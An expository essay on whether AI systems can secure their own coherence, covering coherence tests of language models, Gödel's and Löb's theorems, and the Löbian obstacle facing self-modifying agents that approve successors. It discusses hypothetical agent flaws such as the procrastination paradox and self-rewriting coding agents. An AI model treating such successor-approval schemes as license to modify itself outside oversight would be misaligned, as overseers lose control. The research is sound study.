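# Whether an artificial system can make itself coherent without outside input

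## The argument and the four claims it runs together

Coherence is how well a system's beliefs, probabilities, preferences or answers fit together. Suppose a language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, gives a 60% probability that a bill passes and, in a separate conversation, a 60% probability that it fails. Exactly one of these will happen, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%. If the model bought a ticket on each outcome for 60 cents, with the winning ticket worth $1, the seller would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whether or not the bill passed. What could the model do about this without outside input?

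Some of it looks easy, because a model with both numbers in its prompt can add them up and lower one or both. But 60/40, 40/60 and 50/50 all remove the fault, and the original two numbers give no reason to prefer any of them. A sceptic will add that the same model that produced the fault is also computing the sum. This worry about the checker leads to a familiar argument that no system, human or artificial, can secure its own coherence from within.

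### Kinds of coherence

People who make the argument rarely say which kind of coherence they mean. Five kinds matter, and a system can have one without having another.

| Kind | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | No contradiction follows from what the system holds | "Every bill that passes becomes law", "this bill passed", "this bill is not law" |
| Probabilistic coherence | Degrees of belief obey the probability axioms | 60% for "passes", 60% for "fails" |
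| Stable preferences | Choices fit a single ranking of the options | Tea over coffee, coffee over juice, juice over tea |
| Mutual support | Beliefs give reasons for one another | "Copper conducts electricity" and "Paris is in France", which agree but lend each other nothing |
| Agreement between self-description and behaviour | Reports about oneself match what one does | A model reports that it never gives medical doses, then gives one |

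Probabilistic coherence has the most exact definition. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. Such a combination is called a "Dutch book". Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, score incoherence as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar of total stake. The 60/60 pair scores 0.10, since selling half a ticket on each outcome brings in 60 cents and pays out 50 whichever outcome occurs. The score also equals the distance to the nearest coherent answer, which here is 50/50, ten points from each stated figure. Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models fourteen related questions about a stock's next-day return, each in a separate session. Average scores ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small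 3.2, about twice the score of the 60/60 pair.

Frontier models seldom make errors as plain as 60/60. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them in October 2026 and found that their probabilities over a full set of alternatives typically summed to within 0.02 of one. Errors appeared when a model had to reason through a hidden fact. In one test item, newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and the hidden fact is whether one of the papers is careful. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. Closure has a probability of 0.114 if it is and 0.374 if it is not, so the overall probability must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately and compared the direct answer for the overall probability with the one implied by the model's other answers. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1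 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps that persisted after rewording. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, had already found that models often broke the rules of probability, in patterns like those of human judges.

All these tests apply to a model's outputs, and it is an open question whether anything behind those outputs counts as belief. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that a language model has no single probability for an answer, since the probability it states can differ from its probability of producing the answer's first word. *Are language models rational?* (2024) goes further, doubting that a model's internal probabilities are degrees of belief at all, because they apply to the next piece of text and not to propositions.

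Economists have a comparable test for preferences. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could afford another reveals a preference for the basket bought, and these preferences must not form a cycle. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, builds on the economist Sydney Afriat's theorem that choices pass a precise version of this test exactly when some utility function, a numerical scale of how good each basket is, would produce them. An experimenter can run the test on a model's choices without needing correct answers to compare them with. The evidence on whether models' preferences are this orderly is contested. Andrews cites work in which larger models came close to maximising expected utility, and later stress tests in which a good deal of incoherence remained.

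*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats agreement between a model's self-description and its behaviour as another form of consistency. Its examples show how this definition can bring in outside input. Anyone can send a model two requests to test its report that it would refuse one and grant the other. Testing its report that it gets about 70% of mathematics questions right requires an answer key, because the model cannot determine by itself which of its answers were right.

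### Outside input, past and fresh

Outside input is anything that reaches the system from beyond itself. For a language model, this includes the text, labels and rewards used to train it, the task description, results from tools such as a calculator or search engine, observations of a running program or the physical world, and the words of people or other models.

Much of this input arrives during training, before anyone types a question. A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the network receives passages of text, most of it by human authors, cut into short pieces called tokens. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which does little except continue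 text. Developers then fine-tune it on prompts paired with good answers, again by raising the probability of those answers. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own answers, these are scored, and training raises the expected score. The scores can come from human preferences or from an oracle, a source of correct labels independent of the model, such as an answer key or a program that runs the model's code. They can also come from the model itself. Pres and colleagues describe a set-up in which a model grades its own summaries of Reddit posts and training pushes it towards the summaries with high grades. A set-up is a closed loop if all answers, judgments and rewards come from the model being improved.

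Pres and colleagues also note that the standard objectives score each answer separately. No term links the answer to "will the bill pass?" with the answer to "will the bill fail?", so a model can still give 60% to both after a great deal of training. They allow that consistency across questions may emerge anyway with a large enough model and enough data.

Once training ends, a model's weights normally stay fixed, and new information enters only through the text of the prompt, including whatever tools add to it. We can therefore distinguish past input, which is already in the weights, from fresh input, which arrives during the process under discussion. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction when it says that a model told to improve its previous answer has only its training and the text already in the prompt to work with.

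A trained model therefore never starts from nothing. It learned from human text that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 100%, and that a bill cannot both pass and fail. Even when a model outputs "I am uncertain about this answer", it may only be reproducing the way people write in similar places, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026). For a trained model, "without outside input" can thus only mean "without fresh input". A critic who also counts past input sets the standard too high, because by that standard no trained model or educated person does anything unaided.

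A system cannot simply copy coherence from its past input either. *Are language models rational?* considers the objection that the training text is itself incoherent, so a model that captured it faithfully would be incoherent too. The paper replies that pieces of evidence can conflict even though the world they describe is consistent.

### The argument in five premises

Chang (2024), in *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models*, puts the argument as an aphorism: "No system can fully validate its own reasoning from within". Chang applies it to single models and human minds alike and appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which the next section sets out. The proposed remedy is a group of models that act as "external mirrors" for one another. In full, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

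1. A system can check its coherence only with its own reasoning.
2. The soundness of that reasoning is part of what is in question.
3. So the check presupposes what it should show.
4. What a system cannot certify, it cannot secure.
5. So coherence must come from outside.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since a calculator or another reader would count as outside input. But a very similar premise holds even with outside input. A model given an answer key still has to use the reasoning that is in doubt to read the key and compare it with its own answer. If circularity alone ruled out self-checking, it would seem to rule out learning from anyone else as well.

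Premise 2 matters more in some cases than in others. To find the fault in 60/60, a model only needs to add the two numbers and know what they should total. The check works even if the model's political judgment is very poor. Circularity is a serious problem when the same flaw affects both the answer and the check, as when a model misreads the bill and then reviews its forecast under the same misreading. The errors are then correlated, so agreement between the answer and the check is weak evidence that the answer is right.

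So the interim conclusion in premise 3 is too strong for easy checks and about right for hard ones. Even a sound check covers only the questions asked. Adding questions can raise Andrews and Sarkar's score but never lower it, so a model that scores zero may still turn out to be incoherent when asked more. A positive score, though, shows that the answers are incoherent.

The argument goes wrong at premise 4, which moves from certifying coherence to having it. If "secure" means "establish that one has", the premise is trivially true, but it follows only that the certificate must come from outside. If "secure" means "have", the premise is false. A pocket calculator gives sums that agree with each other and has no means of certifying anything. Similarly, when the economists Andrews and Sarkar put all fourteen stock questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single query, its incoherence fell to about the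 level that rounding alone would produce. Andrews and Sarkar, rather than the model, certified this, using a linear program. (The layout of the query was itself new input, though it carried no information about what the probabilities should be.) Chang's aphorism is about validating, and does not claim that a system without mirrors cannot be coherent.

A defender could try to fill the gap with evidence that systems that cannot certify their reasoning also fail to improve it in practice. DeVilling argues for something like this, claiming that systems without new evidence "conserve their ignorance". The experiment ran 144 sequences on three small models from 2024, and in each sequence a model revised its own answer ten times. Without outside help, the amount of rewriting, measured by edit distance, fell by 55% between the early and late rounds, and accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level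 or dropped slightly. A single outside check at the third round raised the amount of rewriting by 28%. The flat accuracy is some evidence for DeVilling's claim, but the edit distances are much weaker evidence, because a model that has reached a coherent answer should stop rewriting it, and new text in the prompt tends to produce new text in the reply whether or not it helps. DeVilling did not measure coherence in any of the senses in the table.

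### Four claims

With the slide in premise 4 out in the open, the conclusion that "coherence must come from outside" can stand for any of four claims:

- **Being.** A system cannot be coherent without outside input.
- **Becoming.** A system that starts out incoherent cannot become coherent without outside input.
- **Certifying.** A system cannot establish, by proof or good evidence, that it is coherent or reliable without outside input.
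- **Evidence of truth.** The coherence of a system's answers is no sign that they are true unless outside input stands behind them.

The claim about being is the easiest to refute, at least for probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar mention a forecaster who assigns probability one to a single outcome, in which every stock rises by exactly 150%. This forecaster is therefore coherent on any set of events, and needs no knowledge of stocks. The forecast is also almost certainly wrong, so someone could give up the claim about being because of this case and hold the claim about evidence more firmly.

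For a trained model, the question about becoming coherent is whether it can change in that way without new input. Pres and colleagues think developers can often enforce consistency without an external source of truth. They also warn of degenerate results, such as a model that avoids contradicting itself by giving overly cautious answers. That model would still satisfy the claim about becoming coherent, even if it were of little use.

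What a system must do to certify itself depends on the standard used. Gödel's theorems are about formal proof, and a system that cannot prove its own consistency might still gather decent evidence of its reliability. The word "fully" in Chang's aphorism doesn't specify a standard, which makes the aphorism easier to defend but less informative.

Two studies found that more coherent answers tend to be more accurate, but neither counts against the argument on evidence of truth. Every model tested had abundant past input, so the results don't show whether coherence would be evidence of truth in a system that had none. Andrews and Sarkar ranked their fifteen models by coherence and by accuracy, and the two rankings nearly matched, with a correlation of 0.91. Within each of the seven models that Potash tested, answers with larger internal gaps also had larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62).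 Part of that link is arithmetic, since two different numbers for the same probability cannot both be right.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) defines the two properties so that checking whether a chain of reasoning matches the world requires looking at the world, while checking whether it is coherent does not. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (2026) contains a theorem on the extreme case, in which two environments yield exactly the same text but have different correct answers. A judge that sees only the text must treat them alike, so it cannot be reliably right in both, however capable it is. The theorem applies when the answer depends on something outside the text, such as the reply of a remote server or the current state of a software project, but not when the text itself is enough to justify the answer, as in a proof with every step written out. Even where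 the theorem applies, the judge can still look for contradictions in the text.

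## What the incompleteness theorems say about proving one's own consistency

Chang's aphorism appeals to the second incompleteness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel announced in 1931. The theorem concerns only consistency, the narrowest of the five kinds of coherence, and only one way of certifying it, formal proof. People often read it more loosely. Franzén observes in *Incompleteness Everywhere* that "consistent", "complete" and "system" have everyday senses as well as technical ones, so it is no surprise that people have applied the theorem far outside mathematics.

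### Proofs as numbers

A formal theory has an exact language, axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a computer program must be able to check whether a given list is a proof. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), whose axioms govern zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. PA also has induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property its language can express, so there are infinitely many, but a program can easily check whether a given sentence is one of them.

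PA's statements are about numbers, but consistency is a fact about proofs, so Gödel used a code to turn proofs into numbers. Each symbol gets a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The formula "0 = 0" then becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. Using these as the exponents of successive primes gives a single number, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. Since a proof is a sequence of formulas, the same method gives each proof a number, and checking a proof becomes a calculation that PA can carry out.

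So "n is the number of a proof of A" is a statement of arithmetic, like "n is divisible by 7" but far longer. □A is the usual notation for "some number is the number of a proof of A". An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including 0 = 1, so a theory is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1. The consistency statement of a theory T, written Con(T), is therefore "not □(0 = 1)".

### The second theorem

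A theory T does not prove Con(T) if it meets four conditions:

- T is consistent.
- A program can list T's axioms.
- T contains enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs. PA has more than enough. The usual argument fails for Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker system without induction.
- The formula □ expresses provability in T in a standard way.

The last condition has three parts. If T proves A, then T proves □A. T proves that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, then B is provable. And T proves that if □A, then □□A. The second part is easy to see, because we can put the two proofs end to end and add B as a final line. Proving the third for PA takes about a dozen pages, according to the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*.

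Without this condition the theorem would be false. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant of provability that counts a proof of A only if no proof of "not A" has a smaller number. If a theory is consistent, the same sentences are provable in Rosser's sense as in the ordinary sense. Yet PA proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. There is a proof in PA of "not 0 = 1", with some number k. PA also proves, case by case, that no number up to k is a proof of 0 = 1, and any later proof would not count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the second theorem is about a sentence that must in some sense mean that the theory is consistent.

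Gödel's proof uses a sentence G for which T proves "G if and only if not □G". People often say that G states its own unprovability. The encyclopedia entry warns against taking this literally, and the proof needs only the equivalence. Suppose T proved G. Then T would prove □G, by the first part of the condition, and "not □G", by the equivalence. T would then be inconsistent, so if T is consistent, it does not prove G.

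Nothing in that argument is beyond T itself. With an arrow for "implies", T can prove each of these lines:

1. □G → □(□G → 0 = 1), because T proves G → (□G → 0 = 1)
2. □G → (□□G → □(0 = 1)), from line 1 and the second part of the condition
3. □G → □□G, by the third part
4. □G → □(0 = 1), from lines 2 and 3
5. Con(T) → not □G, which is line 4 turned round

If T proved Con(T), it would prove "not □G" by line 5, and hence G. But a consistent theory does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(T) either.

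### Löb's theorem and self-trust

The second theorem is a special case of a result Martin Löb published in 1955. Under the same conditions, T proves "if P is provable in T, then P" only if T proves P.

Goldbach's conjecture, a long-standing open problem, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA proves the conjecture itself. This is surprising at first because the conditional seems to claim much less than the conjecture.

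Löb's proof uses a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". A proof of S would give us proofs of both "if S is provable, then P" and "S is provable", and so a proof of P. We can formalize this reasoning in T, so T proves □S → □P. By assumption T also proves □P → P, so it proves □S → P. That is equivalent to S, so T proves S. T therefore proves □S, and hence P.

The second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is 0 = 1. Con(T) is the statement that 0 = 1 is not provable in T. If T proved Con(T), it would also prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because a conditional with a false first half is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, so T would be inconsistent.

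Full self-trust would mean proving □P → P (if P is provable, then P) for every sentence P. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory can prove this only when it already proves P, in which case the implication adds nothing. This limit is not evidence that the theory is unreliable. If PA proves only truths, then every instance of □P → P for PA is true, including the ones PA doesn't prove.

We can also add the missing trust by hand. Take ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and add Con(ZFC) as a new axiom. If everything ZFC proves is true, the same holds of the larger theory, which now proves that ZFC is consistent. But it doesn't prove its own consistency, so we can add another axiom, and another after that, without ever reaching a theory that certifies itself. (The same ladder appears in work on artificial agents that rewrite their own code.)

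Alfred Tarski's theorem shows that no formula True(x) in T's own language allows T to prove "True(A) if and only if A" for every sentence A. With such a formula, we could build a sentence equivalent to its own untruth, as in the liar paradox, and T would be inconsistent. So although a single sentence in T's language can express "T is consistent", the stronger claim "everything T proves is true" takes a richer language. PA can still define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity.

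### What does not follow

The theorem assumes that T is consistent, so it can hardly show that consistency needs outside help. Of the four claims, it bears only on the one about certifying, and even there it covers only proofs in T. The encyclopedia entry stresses that many theories can be conclusively shown to be consistent by arguments of a kind mathematicians generally accept.

As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, a proof of Con(T) in T would give no reason to think that T is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. A consistent theory can also prove its own inconsistency. If PA is consistent, then so is the theory formed by adding the axiom that PA is inconsistent, since otherwise PA would prove Con(PA), as Oxford University Press (2016) explains on its blog. Yet this new theory proves that it is itself inconsistent.

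The theorem's most serious consequence was for David Hilbert's project of proving the consistency of strong theories in a weak one that nobody doubted. If ZFC does not prove that ZFC is consistent, then neither does PA or any other theory whose theorems ZFC also proves. A proof of a theory's consistency therefore has to use something that the theory lacks.

Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that PA is consistent is the best-known example. It relies on ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω + 1 and eventually by ω × 2, ω², ω to the power ω, and towers of such powers of every finite height. The first ordinal beyond all these towers is ε₀. Gentzen assumed a principle of induction up to ε₀, which implies that nobody can count down forever from an ordinal below ε₀. In outline, he attached an ordinal to each proof and showed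 how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. A proof of a contradiction would therefore lead to an endless descent, which the assumption rules out.

Someone who doubts PA must now decide instead whether to trust induction up to ε₀, which PA cannot prove. Gentzen's proof still helps, because the rest of the argument needs much less than PA and, according to the encyclopedia entry, limited principles of this kind are acceptable even to constructivists, who are wary of infinite sets. The position is worse for ZFC, because a proof in a still stronger theory is unlikely to reassure someone who doubts ZFC.

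There is also no general method for establishing a theory's consistency from outside it. Torkel Franzén's 2005 guide to the use and abuse of Gödel's theorem, quoted in the blog post *more gödel*, gives the example of PA with Goldbach's conjecture added as an axiom. This theory is consistent if and only if the conjecture is true. If the conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and PA could prove by calculation that this number is not the sum of two primes, contradicting the axiom. So someone who cannot settle the conjecture cannot establish that the theory is consistent, even by reasoning outside it.

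Having two theories certify each other, like Chang's "external mirrors", does not avoid this limit. Suppose T and S both meet the theorem's conditions, T proves Con(S), and S proves Con(T). Then T can prove its own consistency as follows. If T were inconsistent, it would have a proof of 0 = 1, and S could confirm this by calculation. But S also proves Con(T), so S would be inconsistent, which contradicts Con(S). T therefore proves Con(T), which the second theorem rules out. A longer circle of theories fails for the same reason. By the standard of formal proof, mirrors help only if at least one of them assumes more than the theory it reflects, and no theory in the circle proves that one consistent.

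### Exceptions and what they cost

Some theories escape the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. Dan Willard has built "self-verifying" theories that prove their own consistency and still contain a fair amount of arithmetic. They can handle particular products, but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), Willard reports that two of his exceptions no longer hold if we add the assumption that multiplying whole numbers always gives a result, though the same approach is compatible with a generalised form of the floating-point multiplication that computers use. Roughly, multiplication matters because the usual proof of Gödel's theorem needs very large numbers to code proofs about proofs, and repeated multiplication reaches them much faster than repeated addition. Starting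 from 2, ten doublings give 2,048, while ten squarings give a 309-digit number.

Several of these theories also prove their consistency only for restricted methods of proof, such as semantic tableaux, which search for a contradiction by breaking sentences into their parts. Willard acknowledges the limits in the title of a 2005 paper, listed in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013), which refers to the "partial respects" in which such a system can verify its own consistency. The earlier objection still applies, because an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency.

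Presburger arithmetic gives up more, since it has addition but no multiplication. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that it is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence in its language. A program can therefore decide any of its sentences and will answer "no" to 0 = 1, but this checks the theory's consistency from outside. The theory cannot define multiplication in general, so it cannot carry out the usual coding of proofs, and it has no sentence about its own consistency to prove. It cannot even state Goldbach's conjecture, since the definition of a prime needs multiplication.

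Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, has argued since *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that PA, without being weakened, proves its own consistency if we formulate consistency correctly. In his view, Hilbert's notion of consistency is that no actual finite list of formulas is a proof of a contradiction. Artemov expresses this as a scheme, an infinite series of sentences: "0 is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1", "1 is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1", and so on.

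If PA is consistent, it proves every sentence in the series, since each needs only a calculation. These separate proofs do not prove the whole series, because we would still have to see from outside PA that the calculations always come out right. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) therefore defines a proof of a scheme as a pair consisting of a selector and a verifier. The selector is a computable function that takes a number n and produces a PA proof of the nth sentence. The verifier is a single PA proof that the selector always succeeds.

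Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, sketches a selector for the consistency scheme. Given a derivation, the selector finds a bound on the complexity of its formulas. PA can define truth for formulas up to that bound, and it proves that the axioms in the derivation are true by this definition and that the rules preserve truth. Every line of the derivation is therefore true, so it cannot end in 0 = 1, which is false. By Tarski's theorem, no single truth definition covers all derivations, but the selector can choose a new one for each.

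None of this contradicts Gödel. The verifier shows that for every n, PA proves the nth sentence. To get from there to Con(PA), which requires the nth sentence to be true for every n, PA would have to prove that whatever it proves is true, and Löb's theorem rules this out. Artemov accepts this and argues that Con(PA) is too strong a requirement. PA's axioms also fit "non-standard" number systems, which contain infinite elements besides the ordinary numbers. In some of these systems, an infinite element passes the test for being the number of a proof of 0 = 1, although it codes no real proof.

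Artemov answers several objections, and two of his answers concede a good deal. The first is to the familiar objection that an inconsistent PA would also prove the scheme. He replies that the reassurance comes from the ordinary mathematical argument, and that writing it out in PA only confirms that it uses no assumptions from outside PA. But that argument uses PA's axioms to show that they are true, so it should not persuade anyone who doubts them.

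The second objection is that a trivial construction also satisfies the definition. Take a selector that checks whether n is the number of a proof of 0 = 1. If it is not, the selector writes out the calculation showing this. If it is, the selector derives "n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1" from the contradiction, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA proves that this selector always succeeds, but its success is no evidence of consistency. Artemov excludes it with an informal judgment about which proofs are genuine, and rightly points out that defenders of the Gödelian view need a similar judgment to exclude Rosser's version of provability. The formal part of the proof, which PA can supply, therefore does not distinguish a real certificate from a sham, and someone has to understand the argument to do so.

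Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire observed that PA cannot prove the consistency scheme for PA plus Con(PA), or for any theory stronger than that. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, calls this a firm upper limit on Artemov's programme, but also shows that PA proves the scheme for infinitely many theories somewhat stronger than PA.

### Finite sets of beliefs

Anyone can use a truth table to check whether a finite list of beliefs built from simple propositions with "and", "or", "not" and "if" is consistent. Gödel's theorem does not apply to such a list. For example, the beliefs "if the bill passes, taxes rise" and "the bill passes or taxes rise" contain two simple propositions, so their table has four rows. Both beliefs are true in the row where the bill passes and taxes rise, and one such row is enough to show that they are consistent. A University of Miami course page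 recommends checking a set of axioms this way before drawing conclusions from it.

The restriction to simple propositions matters as much as the finite length. Robinson arithmetic has only seven axioms, but they contain "for all numbers". Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every sentence with words like "all" and "some", whether it can be proved from logic alone. So no program can decide, for every finite set of such sentences, whether the set is consistent.

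For simple propositions, the obstacle is computing time. Each new proposition doubles the number of rows in the truth table, so ten propositions need 1,024 rows and twenty need about a million. Cherniak (1986), in *Minimal Rationality*, gives the example of 138 logically independent propositions, far fewer than any adult believes. Their table has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Even a computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, around 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, would need about 60 billion years, more than four times the age of the universe. Cherniak (1983) had already complained that philosophers idealise the memory of the agents they describe, and had proposed a theory of "minimal" rationality instead of an ideal one.

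The example uses truth tables, but there are often quicker methods. If the 138 propositions fall into thirteen groups of ten and one of eight, and no belief connects two groups, we can check each group separately and need only 13,568 rows. Practical programs exploit this sort of structure and often handle much larger problems, but every known method still takes exponential time on some inputs. A fast general method exists if and only if the complexity classes P and NP are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists the P versus NP question among the important open problems.

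A consistent set of this kind has a short certificate, a single truth-table row in which every belief is true. Finding that row may take longer than the system has, but checking it is quick. If an outsider supplies the row, the system can skip the search and confirm that the set is consistent without having to trust the outsider.

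## Whether the theorems limit artificial reasoners

The incompleteness theorems apply most directly to an agent that works by formal proof. Suppose a theory T meets the conditions of the second theorem, and an agent acts only when it has found a proof in T that the action is safe. The agent then needs such a proof before it can build a successor or rewrite its own code. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied whether an agent of this kind could approve an improved version of itself.

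### The Löbian obstacle

The first agent, A, builds a successor, B. B uses the same theory T and also acts only on proofs, but it is faster or better at finding them. A therefore cannot work out in advance what B will do. If it could, it would have little reason to build B.

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. The Alignment Forum's entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, and so had good grounds to believe that its moves would tend towards winning. A is in a similar position. It cannot prove "B will open valve 2, and opening valve 2 is safe", so it has to prove something general, such as "every action B takes is safe". The natural proof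 has three steps:

1. If B takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every action B takes is safe.

A can establish step 1 by reading B's code. Step 2 is □P → P, where P is "this action is safe", and A needs T to prove it for every action B might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves it for a given action only if T already proves that the action is safe. If T can't prove that even one of B's possible actions is safe, A can't establish step 2.

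Suppose T proves that opening valve 3 is dangerous. B will open the valve only if T also proves that opening it is safe, which would make T inconsistent. To rule this out, A would have to prove in T that T is consistent, which it can't do because of the second theorem. This is the Löbian obstacle. An agent that considers leaving itself unchanged faces the same obstacle, because its future self is also a successor that uses T. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that an agent about to modify itself cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change.

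Nothing here suggests that B is dangerous. If T proves only truths, B will never open valve 3. But A's designers made certification a condition of acting, so A cannot secure what it cannot certify, as the fourth premise of the argument in the first section claims.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to give B a weaker theory, from a lower rung of the ladder of theories in the previous section. An agent three rungs up can approve a successor two rungs up, and so on down to the bottom, where the approvals stop. Each agent in the line can prove strictly less than the one before it, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes, whereas self-improvement was supposed to make each agent stronger than the last.

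Researchers have also tried infinite sequences of theories in which each trusts the next. Some of these sequences allow too much trust. Suppose an agent's goal is for somebody to press a button, no matter when. The agent can leave the job to tomorrow's version of itself, which acts only if it can prove that somebody will press the button. That seems to guarantee the result, so the agent waits. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. This is usually called the procrastination paradox.

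*Paradoxes of rational agency* replaces provability with a notion of what an agent may assert, which follows different rules. This lets a system affirm its own soundness in a certain sense, but trusting a second agent to act is harder than trusting its judgment that an action is permitted. One proposed solution is to use the second agent only to prove theorems and forbid it to act. For an agent that rewrites itself, the equivalent is to prevent it from changing some of its code.

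Another approach is to change the logic of belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that logics widely used in game theory, computer science and philosophy assume that an agent believes whatever the logic proves, draws the consequences of its beliefs, and, if it believes something, believes that it believes it. These three assumptions match the three conditions on □ in the previous section. Many such logics add that the agent never believes a contradiction. If the language of such a logic also contains sentences like G, which refer to the agent's own beliefs, the logic proves "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this. Any such repair must weaken at least one of the assumptions.

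A could also check B's proofs one at a time. Because of Löb's theorem, A cannot trust proofs it has not seen, but if B hands over a proof that opening valve 2 is safe, A can verify it line by line and adopt the conclusion. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes something similar for programs that inspect and modify themselves. Such programs have long been hard to analyze because they can change the meaning of their own code while they run. If every modification must come with a proof, one can prove properties of the whole system. Amin thinks progress in program verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting. But somebody has to find a proof for each change, and the checker must either stay fixed or change only under some other authority.

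Today's self-rewriting programs mostly avoid the obstacle by not relying on proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes recent coding agents that edit their own code, building up a tree of modified versions and favouring those that score higher on software engineering benchmarks. The scores are new outside input, but they are evidence rather than proof and can mislead. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between how well a version scores and how promising its descendants are. These agents therefore have trouble judging their successors, but not because of Löb's theorem.

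### Replacing proof with probability

An agent that acts on probabilities can build B without proving step 2, as long as B's actions are likely enough to be safe. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to such agents, though Armstrong did not show that they would approve successors like themselves.

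In the same year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz showed how much probability loosens the limits on describing oneself. They considered a function P that gives every sentence of a language a probability, where the language has a symbol for P itself. P is coherent in the sense that it obeys the probability axioms and gives probability 1 to every theorem of a background theory. Their reflection principle says that for every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

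If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

Christiano and his co-authors proved that there is a coherent P that can describe its own values to within any margin of error, however small. For example, if P assigns rain a probability of 0.3, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that its own probability for rain lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and also to the statement that it lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001.

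The margin cannot be zero. Some sentence G is equivalent to "P(G) is less than ½". If P(G) were less than ½, then by the principle P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so to G. If P(G) were more than ½, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so 0 to G. Both cases are contradictions, so P(G) is exactly ½, and "P(G) is less than ½" is false. But P gives this false sentence a probability of ½, because it is equivalent to G, even though P assigns probability 1 to the value being extremely close to ½.

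P cannot be certain of the reflection principle either, at least if it is also certain of its own coherence. If it were certain of both, then by the argument in the last paragraph it would also be certain that P(G) is exactly ½, and therefore that G is false. P(G) would then be 0, not ½.

The result also provides no method for computing P. No program could even approximate P to within a quarter, because the approximation would separate the sentences the theory proves from those it refutes, and no program can do that for a theory with this much arithmetic. (Logical induction, which a later section covers, gives up perfect coherence at each moment in order to have something a program can run.)

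The principle does not require P to be accurate, which is its most important omission for A, the agent deciding whether to build B. It would hold just as well for a P that gives rain a probability of 0.3 in a place where it rains every day. The principle ensures that a system's self-description matches its behaviour, but A needs some reason to think that B's probabilities are accurate. Demski and colleagues come closer to A's problem by sketching conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their properties from one version to the next.

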